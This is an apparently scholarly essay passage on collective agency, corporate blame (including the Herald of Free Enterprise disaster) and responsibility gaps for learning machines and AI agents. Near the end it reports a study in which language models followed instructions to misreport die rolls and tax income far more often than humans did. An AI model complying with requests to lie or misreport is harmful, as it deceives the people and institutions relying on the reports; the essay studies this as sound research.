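- accept every consistent combination of views that members might hold;
- give each member equal weight;
- settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question;
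- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

Groups that want to remain consistent usually give up the third requirement and let some answers depend on others. For example, the directors can take a provisional vote, compare it with their past decisions and, if the two conflict, choose which to revise. The firm's judgments still depend entirely on what its members think and do, but they need not match the members' views on each question.

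Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents form. On Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only a group that is already an agent could undertake that. One solution is to treat the founding as a joint action. List points out that people can carry a sofa downstairs together without forming a further agent, and founders could presumably likewise sign a charter together. The group agent would appear only once they start to follow the charter.

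### A test for treating several agents as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a mathematical test of whether several agents form a single agent. Roughly, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone intervenes on its members.

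The detailed model represents each member's decisions, the chance events around them and the outcomes. Members make each decision by a rule, called a policy, and policies can respond to one another. A member counts as an agent with a certain goal if its policy is the best available one for that goal, whatever the other policies and the environment are like. Anything can meet this definition if the goal scores every outcome the same, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if it behaves differently in at least two of the possible circumstances.

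Two translations connect the detailed model with the simple one. One of them, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as thousands of purchases into a total. The other, ω, turns interventions on the members into interventions on the single agent. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y, in the detailed model) = P(V\* after ω(y), in the simple model),

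where V is what happens in the detailed model and V\* is what happens in the simple one. In other words, summarising the results of a real intervention must give the same probabilities as summarising the intervention first and letting the simple model predict the results.

*Actor-critic* systems, a common design in machine learning, show how a pair can have a goal that neither part has. The actor chooses whichever action the critic predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately, whether the reward is high or low. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent maximising the real reward is a valid abstraction of the two. This explains how the pair can have an incentive to manipulate its surroundings even though a standard analysis finds no such incentive in either part.

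They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if each member has a fixed policy that nothing else in the model affects, provided that the simple model does not merge different situations to which the group might respond. Under those assumptions, if the buyer, the engineer and the planner at the drain-cleaner firm had routines that nothing could change, the three would not make up a non-trivial agent. The firm as a whole is a better candidate, since it changes its routines when prices or regulations change.

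To see whether the way a group votes matters, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and were harmed by the world total. The researchers changed how much the citizens liked pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into new goals for five countries, each modeled as a single agent. They then compared the model's predictions with a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution.

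| How each country decides | Model's error | Baseline's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: citizens report preferences and pay for the costs their reports impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

With the first two procedures, thinking of each country as an agent was useful, but with a randomly chosen dictator it was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. This supports French's idea that the decision structure is what matters, but the support is limited because the researchers assumed a particular form for the countries' goals, and the failure with random dictators may partly reflect how hard it was to train the network.

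List's critics can also use this test. If the simple model is a valid abstraction, the detailed model makes the same predictions about the group, so one could in principle explain the group's behaviour without a collective agent. In practice, nobody has a detailed model of everyone at an oil company, and treating the company as an agent may be the only workable way to predict what it will do. That may be enough for List's argument, but it is a weaker claim than saying that every explanation needs group agents.

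Passing the test also does not make a group open to blame. Jørgensen and colleagues are interested in behaviour, and they mention that we might ascribe collective agency to markets and even to flowers with their pollinating insects, though nobody would blame the flowers.

### Pettit's three conditions

In 2007 Pettit proposed three conditions that make an agent fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice between options that differ morally, be able to judge which is better, with access to the evidence it needs, and have enough control to act on that judgment. An agent that entirely lacks the ability to judge or to act on its judgments is exempt from blame, while one that partly lacks it has an excuse. List treats three similar conditions as necessary and sufficient: moral agency, relevant information and free choice.

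A firm faces choices that matter morally, and whether it can judge them depends on how it is organised. List sees no reason why a company could not have procedures for deciding what is right and acting on the answer. If a board can form a view on next year's demand, it can also form one on whether a bottle is safe enough to sell. The directors who vote can understand why burning someone is wrong, and the firm can use their understanding just as it uses an engineer's knowledge of plastic. This is a reply to people who would object that a vote is not the same as moral understanding.

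In the drain-cleaner case, the buyer, the engineer and the planner each knew about only one of the three changes, which may excuse them. But List's information requirement is only that an agent have reasonable access to the information, and the firm could have put the facts together in a single meeting. So the firm may lack an excuse that all its employees have.

The firm may not be the only one to blame, though. If a director should have arranged the meeting, the director is to blame as well, and there is no responsibility gap. The firm alone would be responsible only if every individual, including the directors, had a good excuse. For instance, the directors might have inherited a system of separate departments that had worked for decades and that competent outside inspectors had approved. But the better their excuse is, the harder it is to insist that the firm should have known better.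 The argument works best where warnings were spread so widely through the firm that no one person could be expected to notice the pattern, but an ordinary reporting system would have revealed it.

For some harms, no person or group is to blame. List imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by an unforeseeable convergence of pedestrians. The pedestrians cannot make judgments as a group, and neither the police nor the local government did anything wrong. List thinks it may be a mistake to call this a responsibility gap, since the stampede is no different from a natural disaster.

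This reasoning might let a firm escape blame by being too badly organised to make moral judgments. List therefore suggests that the law should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. He and Pettit also defend holding some groups responsible before they are fully fit for it, as parents do with children, because this can encourage the groups to develop the abilities they lack. Treating these groups as responsible may be good policy, but that does not show that they already are.

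### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck as the ferry gained speed, and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives a death toll of 193, while the official inquiry's report, published in September 1987, listed 188 confirmed deaths.

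The assistant boatswain was asleep when he should have closed the doors. The chief officer left the car deck too early and failed to check them. Company orders also required him to be on the bridge before departure. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show whether they were shut. Under the company's standing orders, he was to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem, and he sailed when nobody did.

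The operator, Townsend Thoresen, had received warnings. Its ships had sailed with open doors at least five times before, and managers knew about some of these incidents. Several captains had asked for indicator lights for the doors. One manager asked in reply whether the crew needed a light to tell them if the man in charge of the doors was awake and sober. The company also pressed its officers to leave Zeebrugge early.

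Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found serious negligence by the captain, the chief officer and the assistant boatswain. He also found fault at every level of the company's management, up to the board. In a phrase that List quotes, he described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

In 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter. The court accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, but the law then required the prosecution to show that someone senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty of it. In October 1990 the judge ruled that there was not enough evidence against any of the senior defendants and directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the seven people. The prosecution then dropped the case against the other two. According to a legal commentator whom List cites, the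 court could not give any weight to the company's own sloppiness because it was searching for a guilty individual.

The company seems to have met Pettit's conditions. It could fit the lights or carry on without them, and lives could depend on that choice. The captains' requests and the earlier incidents gave it the information it needed. It also had control, since it fitted lights on its other ships within days of the disaster. French's principle of responsive adjustment supports the same conclusion. The first time a ferry left with its doors open, the company might have called it one sailor's mistake, but by 1987 it had failed to adjust several times.

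One could object that the company was too disorganised to judge anything, since its board had never worked out who was responsible for safety. List replies that such a company should never have had permission to run ferries. But the evidence seems to show that the company was not wholly incapable of judgment, since the captains' requests reached managers who could have acted on them but refused.

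However, the case is weaker evidence of a responsibility gap than its fame suggests, because it had several culprits. List has to stipulate that no individual did wrong to use it as an example of a complete gap. A more modest claim is that the company is responsible for something the individual verdicts leave out. Over several years, different managers answered different requests badly, and the pattern was much worse than any single reply.

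### Do only people act?

Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that a corporation is never morally responsible for what it does. In his view, an agent is responsible for an act only if it formed the intention and carried it out with its own body, and a corporation has no body. When a company dumps waste, for example, an employee opens the valve, and that employee could have refused. David Rönnegard, who wrote a book against corporate moral agency in 2015, also holds that only people have the mental states and autonomy that responsibility requires.

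The claim about bodies is too strong as stated. A gangster who orders a murder is responsible for the death without touching the victim. Velasquez can reply that the gangster at least has a body to give the order with, whereas a company needs someone to give orders for it. List compares employees to parts of a person. My cerebellum helps move my arm, but I am the one waving. I would still be the one waving if a device that was itself an agent replaced my cerebellum. But I would have a mind apart from that device, and it is not obvious what a firm has apart from its people and the ways they work together.

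In later work, Velasquez argued that we attribute intentions to firms only in an "as if" sense, as when we say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. If an intention is whatever plays the right role in guiding behaviour, a firm's plan can be one even if none of its members share it, but firms have no intentions if these require a conscious mind. List accepts that firms have no conscious experience, but does not think that responsibility depends on it.

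Blame also seems to call for guilt, which is hard to imagine in something that feels nothing. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that a corporate agent can have states that function as guilt does. It can recognise that it did wrong, give that recognition weight in its later decisions, apologise and make repairs. This may be enough if blame is meant to change how the wrongdoer acts. It may be less adequate if those who blame want the wrongdoer to suffer, and someone whose hands were burned might reasonably want more from the drain-cleaner firm than a new review procedure.

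### Joint responsibility without a responsible group

Seumas Miller agrees that there is collective responsibility, but he thinks it always belongs to individuals jointly. When people do their parts to reach a shared end, each is responsible for the result together with the others. This can also explain responsibility in large organisations. In a battle, the members of a mortar squad act jointly to destroy the enemy's guns, other units have their own joint tasks, and all these tasks contribute to winning. Committees work by what Miller calls a joint mechanism. The directors on the release board all took part in a vote meant to settle the matter, so they can share responsibility for its result even if none of them wanted it.

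This account does not assume that firms have minds, and it explains much of the Herald case. The managers shared the task of running safe ferries, and they neglected it. The account is less convincing where the harm was not part of any end people shared and they had no clear duty to prevent it. The buyer, the engineer and the planner shared the aim of selling drain cleaner, but that does not make each of them responsible for everything that went wrong with it. Miller could say that the people who should have coordinated their work are jointly responsible for not doing so.

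The two views differ most clearly if the managers who separated the departments died long ago and everyone now at the firm has a good excuse. There may then be no one left to blame on Miller's view, although the firm can still owe compensation, whereas on List's view the firm itself may still be blameworthy. Few real firms are like this, because someone usually keeps an old structure in place and can be asked why. This may be why the two sides agree about most actual disasters.

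### Shielded managers and innocent shareholders

Velasquez also worried that people who are satisfied with punishing a corporation will let the guilty individuals go free. List replies that a group's responsibility does not replace that of its members. Members can still be responsible for carrying out a decision, for authorising it as directors or shareholders, or for designing the organisation that made it. Blaming the firm need not make its managers less responsible.

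That answers the philosophical objection but not the practical one, which is that prosecutors have limited time and may prefer an easy settlement with a company to a difficult trial of its directors. But insisting on individual guilt brought no one to justice in the Herald case, where the company escaped conviction because the case against its senior staff failed. It seems better to judge the firm and its managers separately and not let a verdict on one settle the other.

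Punishing a firm can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders pay for a fine through lower profits, and workers may lose their jobs. Imprisoning a parent can hurt innocent children too, and we still hold the parent responsible. But the harm to others is a reason to choose penalties carefully. List mentions restrictions on a firm's operations as well as fines. French suggested court-ordered bad publicity, which he named the Hester Prynne sanction after the heroine of *The Scarlet Letter*, who has to wear a sign of her offence.

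Some people fear that if firms can be blamed like people, they must also have the rights of people. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court extended certain free-speech rights to corporations. List argues that firms can have rights only where this serves beings who matter for their own sake, and that firms do not matter in that way because they have no experiences. So a firm may need a right to own property or sign contracts, but it has no natural right to free speech. French also denied that his theory supports the ruling. If List is right, a punishment cannot wrong a firm as it might wrong an innocent person, and the harms that matter are those to human beings.

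### Is a firm free enough to blame?

Even if a firm has intentions, it might not be free to choose them. Competitors, investors and regulators might determine what it does, or its members might do everything and leave the firm itself no control.

Hess's 2014 defence of corporate free will responds to the first worry, that outside forces control what a corporation does. She argues that a corporation can have its own commitments, built into its practices, that lead it to respond to the same pressures differently from its rivals. She relies on the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza require of people: acting from one's own process for responding to reasons. Markets and laws limit a firm's options, but people also have to earn a living and obey the law. Townsend Thoresen was under pressure to sail on time, but nothing in the ferry business stopped it from putting a light on the bridge.

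List and Pettit compare a group and its members to boiling water and its molecules in a sealed flask. When the flask cracks, a particular molecule has struck the glass hard enough to break it. But the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would, so we say that the boiling broke the flask. Similarly, a company may be organised so that if one clerk doesn't place an order, another will. The company then controls whether an order is placed, even though the individual clerk controls the signature on it.

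In his later account, List looks for what made the difference to the outcome. If Townsend Thoresen had decided to fit the lights, its ships would have had them, whichever manager signed the form. If a different manager had sent the same refusal, the ships would still have lacked them. So the company's decision explains the missing lights better than who wrote the memo does. List adds that to be responsible, a company must have been able to choose differently, and often it could, as when a board considers a safer plan and rejects it.

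These arguments do not show that every firm is free enough. A company with one owner who makes every decision may have no reasons apart from the owner's, in which case blaming the company adds nothing to blaming the owner. A firm whose procedures respond only to profit might react quickly to a lawsuit but not at all to an injury that will never cost it money. If responsibility requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons, such a firm resembles JoJo, the dictator's son, and may be exempt. But the people who made it that way, or who could change it and don't, would still bear some responsibility.

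## The responsibility gap for learning machines, and its critics

People who build a machine that learns often can't tell what it has learned. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such machines can therefore do harm for which nobody is responsible.

Normally, he observed, a manual describes what a machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control from the maker, and responsibility along with it. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is, because nobody expects candles to explode. This division breaks down when nobody can fully describe what the machine will do. Put as numbered steps, the argument is:

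1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody can predict or control well enough what some learning machines will do.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

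Matthias assumes the third premise and concentrates on the second. In one example, a rover on Mars stores images of the ground it crosses and how hard each crossing was, then uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the choice of route depended on what the rover recorded after landing. In another example, a lift learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error while carrying passengers.

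The model inside a current AI agent usually stops learning before deployment. But Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe long-running agents that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour, so the people who set them up face much the same uncertainty as they would with a model that kept learning.

Matthias also describes a rover that doesn't learn. A technician steers it from Earth through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He doesn't treat this as a problem, and it isn't obvious why the same loss should become one when the rover picks its own route. A responsibility gap also requires that blame seem called for, and the four steps above don't show that it is.

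### Running a machine you know you can't predict

Some critics deny the first premise, that responsibility requires control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but is still responsible because he knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. Likewise, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can't know when or where it will make a mistake, but knows or should know that it might kill civilians.

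Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He allows that the lift's maker might be to blame for selling such lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. He also describes a system for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. If they were open about its limits, they don't seem to be to blame for a false alarm.

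So running an unpredictable machine is not always wrong. A village clinic may have a good reason to use the system if the nearest pathologist is a day's drive away, while a rich hospital that uses it to avoid paying a pathologist may not. In both cases, somebody decided that the risk was worth taking, and others can ask whether it was. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain for harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen.

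### How much control does a commander keep?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenged the second premise in 2019. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur in any of them without that order. Suppose a commander tells an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, because in similar situations it would have bombed someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether there is a drone in the region that might bomb someone. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which victim dies.

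This argument does not establish that the drone's commander is to blame. In another of Himmelreich's cases, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for the decision and may owe the families an apology, but is to blame only if the decision was careless. Similarly, the commander is responsible for taking a risk, but whether taking it was wrong depends on the evidence available at the time.

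Matthias replies that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, such a figure doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This standard seems too demanding. Nobody can predict which drunken journey will end in a crash either, but we still blame drunk drivers because we know roughly how dangerous drunk driving is. The second premise is often true if it is about control over particular outcomes, but people can be responsible without that kind of control. If it is about control over risk, it is false for foreseeable kinds of harm.

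Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a harder case, in which the drone knows that the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be expensive. He accepts that a weapon that merely finds its own way to a target raises no new problem. But he claims that the more a machine acts on reasons and ends of its own, the less anyone else can be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich replies that the commander took the risk of bad intentions as well as mistakes. Human cases support this reply, since someone who gives a gun to a person they know to be violent shares the blame if that person chooses to shoot someone.

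Records can also make it easier to hold commanders to account. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US military studies centre, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such logs help show what a commander knew or ignored, but they can't make anyone responsible for what nobody could have known.

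### Would a gap matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Holding someone responsible can mean asking whether an act reflects their character, asking for their reasons, or resenting how little they cared about others. A hospital can owe a patient an explanation for a false diagnosis, and have a duty to prevent the next one, even if nobody there deserves resentment. Tigard is right that blame is not the only response to harm, but people who worry about the gap are usually asking whether anyone is to blame, and the availability of other responses doesn't settle that question.

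Peter Königs asked in 2022 why we should worry about responsibility gaps even if they exist. He argued that those who worry have not made clear when gaps occur, and that the two main objections to gaps fail. These objections are that gaps have bad consequences and that they make it impossible to fight a war justly.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* raises similar doubts. Blame serves partly to prevent further wrongs, but if a hiring algorithm ignores women's letters, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. Blame also serves to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can do too.

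In 2016, John Danaher argued that robots could create a *retribution gap*. When something terrible happens, people want to punish someone who deserves it, but if robots cause more of the harm, there will more often be no such person. Danaher warned that people might then punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

This partly answers Königs, because it explains why a gap could do damage even if justice doesn't require a culprit. However, it depends on how people will react to harm done by machines, and they may come to treat some of it as they treat bad weather. Danaher himself later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that gaps are sometimes welcome, because letting a machine make a tragic choice can spare people a heavy burden. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad to leave the choice to a machine, though whoever chose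 the machine's criteria would still have to defend them.

Sparrow raises the objection about war. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone can be held responsible for killing them, since otherwise we treat them like vermin. He accepts that war will always involve some accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the crucial question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly. Sparrow's requirement also seems easier to meet than he supposes. If Himmelreich is right, a commander can answer for the decision to expose people to the drone, as commanders already do for artillery.

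### Is the idea of a gap incoherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there cannot be any responsibility gaps. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent, such as a machine or a firm, does something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
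3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. In a responsibility gap, blame would be fitting but impossible, so there are no responsibility gaps.

One can question the second step. Someone may seem to have a reason to thank a stranger who saved their life, even if the stranger has since died. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that this person only has a reason to wish they could thank the stranger.

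A bigger problem is that the argument works only if there is no agent of any kind to blame, whereas the definition mentions only human beings. If a firm can be a moral agent, as Christian List thinks, it might be fitting to blame the firm even if every employee has an excuse. The argument also doesn't rule out cases in which blame merely *seems* called for. It shows that blame can't be fitting without a target, but people can still look for a culprit where there is none.

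Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. People often forget that an excuse can make blame inappropriate, or they look only at those closest to the accident. If a machine injures a factory worker, the people running it may have an excuse because the safety officers never installed a guard, in which case the safety officers are to blame. People also make the mistake of imagining that a human adult did what the machine did and concluding that others must bear the same amount of blame. If machines are not moral agents, a toddler is a better comparison, and when a toddler breaks a vase, nobody thinks that others must bear the blame an adult would deserve.

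### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the real problem is the *control gap*. An agent has a control gap when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is roughly moral competence, the ability to respond to moral reasons. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, whether or not he hits anyone, because he is an unacceptable danger to others. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not have one. A machine may be unable to respond to moral reasons, but its makers can build it to act as if it could. The acceptable level of risk can differ between agents, and we may reasonably hold a machine to a higher standard than a person.

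This creates a duty of moral control. The people who design, build, manage and regulate artificial agents must make sure these agents have no control gaps, and an artificial agent that is itself a moral agent shares this duty. The duty is second-order, meaning that it requires putting an agent in a position to meet its other obligations. People can breach it long before anyone is hurt. There are four ways to fulfil it, and each would mean something different for the AI agents at the drain-cleaner firm.

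| Way to close a control gap | What it involves | At the drain-cleaner firm |
|---|---|---|
| Secure moral agency | The agent becomes able to respond to moral reasons | Unavailable if the AI agents lack moral competence |
| Meaningful human control | People understand the system and can change what it does | An engineer sees all three changes together and can stop them |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent harm or limit it | Software blocks shipping until the new mixture passes a pressure test in the new bottle |
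| Social control | Rules limit where and how the agent operates | A regulator requires a new safety test whenever an ingredient changes |

The first two steps increase the agent's control, or its ability to imitate control, while the last two reduce the risk and so the control needed. These steps are a better guide for the firm than a search for culprits, because the firm could have taken three of them before July.

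However, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far in claiming that a machine's control gap must be due to a failure by the people behind it. Suppose a machine has a dangerous defect that no reasonable test would have found. If only knowable risks count, the machine has no control gap, although it is dangerous. If the actual risk counts, it has a control gap, but nobody is to blame for it. Either way, the hardest case for Matthias's critics is unresolved.

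### Can people use a machine to avoid blame?

Philip Pettit and others have worried that responsibility gaps would give people a loophole. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong to escape blame is to blame for doing so. This seems right, but people may not plan so clearly. They might give a vague instruction and not ask how the machine will carry it out.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people behave when they delegate. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting only sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reports to a simple program.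 In a second study, with 801 people, about half of those given the option to delegate did so. The results among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train it | about 50% |
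| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

So people were much more likely to cheat when they didn't have to spell out the lie. But vagueness can't fully explain the cheating, because honesty had already fallen by about 20 percentage points among those who had to write explicit rules. Also, only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who picked at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time, which may explain part of the last result.

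These results support the claim that some ways of giving instructions let people obtain a lie without stating it, but they don't show that people avoided forming a dishonest intention. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what the program would do with each set of examples, the most common answers were correct, so many of the cheaters probably knew what they were choosing. Questions about guilt and other moral emotions produced no clear pattern.

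A third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, supports the same conclusion. Ordinary language allowed participants to hint at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". By the participants' own account, only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. Human readers saw a request to cheat in 40%, so some participants may have hinted at more than they admitted. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

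When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 40% of the time, even though they were paid to follow instructions, while four language models complied about 95% of the time. In a similar study about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, humans complied about 25% of the time and the models about 60%. Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' compliance, most effectively by adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a firm that replaces its staff with compliant machines creates a control gap, because it loses the employees who would have refused.

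The dial also illustrates Himmelreich's point. It set a target for the total, and the program changed rolls at random until they added up to that target. Someone who chose a middle setting had no control over which rolls the program misreported, but was plainly responsible for the false total.

### Which version of the gap survives

Matthias's argument fails for foreseeable kinds of harm, since the people who chose to run the machine can be responsible for the risk they took. It succeeds when everyone involved had good reason to use the machine and had tested it properly, but it did a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and does harm years after its owner has died. The owner is to blame, even after death, if they should have expected this, but nobody is to blame if nobody could have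 expected it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the unforeseeable case an accident, and they may be right, but the victims could still feel that someone ought to answer for it. That leaves a modest responsibility gap, to which Danaher's worry about scapegoats applies.

A gap can also remain when someone *is* to blame, as Thompson noticed in failed organisations. A developer who skips one routine test may be only slightly careless, but if a million people use the product, the harm can be enormous. The argument from incoherence doesn't remove this mismatch between blame and harm, because someone is to blame, though only slightly. Most of us blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, and it is hard to believe that this is simply a mistake. This counts against the reply that blame should depend only on how careless people were.

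Machines that surprise their makers and serve millions of people at once probably make both kinds of gap more common. The first time an AI agent does damage in a new way, its operators may be blameless if nobody could have foreseen it. But once the incident is public, anyone who runs a similar agent without guarding against that harm is taking a known risk.

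## Whether AI systems, and groups that include them, can be responsible

When an AI agent does a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, everyone who built or used it may have a good excuse. The agent itself, or a group that includes it, could still be blamed if either can be responsible. Philosophers who explore this idea usually start with firms, because many people already blame them and courts already punish them.

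### The parallel between firms and AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that firms and AI systems can be agents in the same sense, because each can have goals, a picture of how things are, and the ability to act on both. He doesn't think it matters for agency that a firm runs on people and procedures while an AI system runs on electronics, and he even suggests that a firm is a kind of AI system.

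List expects both firms and AI systems to produce responsibility gaps. As with a firm's members, people are responsible for what an AI system does only if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. But their shares of blame may add up to less than we would assign to a person who had done the same thing. List compares designers to parents, who greatly shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

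List thinks the objection that everything an AI system does comes down to human decisions is even less plausible than the same objection about firms. What a firm does depends entirely on what its members do, whereas the designers of an AI system only help to cause its behaviour, and the system may go on running without them.

List argues that an AI system can be responsible only if it meets the same three conditions as a firm: moral judgment, relevant information and control over its choices. The absence of a person at fault doesn't make the system responsible, just as a hurricane isn't responsible for damage that is nobody's fault. List thought in 2021 that existing systems didn't meet the conditions, but he saw no reason why being electronic should prevent a system from meeting them.

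He illustrates what moral judgment might involve with a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage a parked car's mirror. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, so the self-driving car has to judge for itself. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which would make its behaviour easier to check beforehand, but these are very hard to write down completely. Or they could train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may match human judgment better but makes its behaviour harder to check.

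List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for what it does. Where building a moral agent is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. He wants to stop people from handing risky decisions to a machine and then saying "the algorithm did it".

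### What the condition would cost

Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both halves of List's proposal. Requiring moral AI could keep useful systems off the market. Suppose a hospital's doctors misdiagnose 50 patients in every thousand, and an AI system would misdiagnose 30. If the hospital must wait until the system is a moral agent, 20 more patients in every thousand are misdiagnosed in the meantime. Da Silva points out that regulators can test how well a system works and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, whether or not it understands right and wrong.

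He also wrote that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual. That is out of date, since AI systems now solve hard problems by reasoning through them. But solving problems well doesn't show that a system grasps moral reasons, so his worry about delay is still partly justified.

Da Silva thinks that transferring liability is unfair. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible for the harm, so making one person liable for all of it gives that person more responsibility than they deserve. The burden could also be huge, because a mistaken military strike can do far more harm than the food-safety failures for which the law already imposes strict liability. And it is unclear who should be liable, because the programmers of a medical system that keeps adapting may lose contact with it after the sale, and the hospital can't notice every change.

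One reply is that it is fair to make people accept liability in return for permission to build or use AI. Da Silva answers that the most plausible candidates are people who have already agreed to answer for a company, in which case ordinary corporate responsibility already explains their liability and the parallel with AI adds nothing. At least for medical AI, he prefers a no-fault insurance scheme that would compensate patients without making anyone liable for harm that wasn't their fault.

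The charge of unfairness is stronger against blame than against liability, because liability doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. Blame is also harder to transfer by agreement. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* raises the question of whether people could take responsibility for harm done by AI just by saying that they do. A hospital director can promise to pay and to explain what happened. But if she took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to see how her announcement could make it fitting to resent her. So List's backup could get victims paid, as insurance could, without closing the gap in blame.

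### Is a firm the right model?

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that theories of corporate blame, even if correct, have no implications for AI responsibility, because firms consist of people and act through them, while AI agents don't.

One reason to punish a firm is that its shareholders may then keep a closer watch on its managers. This reason doesn't carry over to an AI agent, which has no shareholders or managers inside it to influence. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to punish a self-driving car that killed someone. Infecting its software with a virus seems to them about as useful as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

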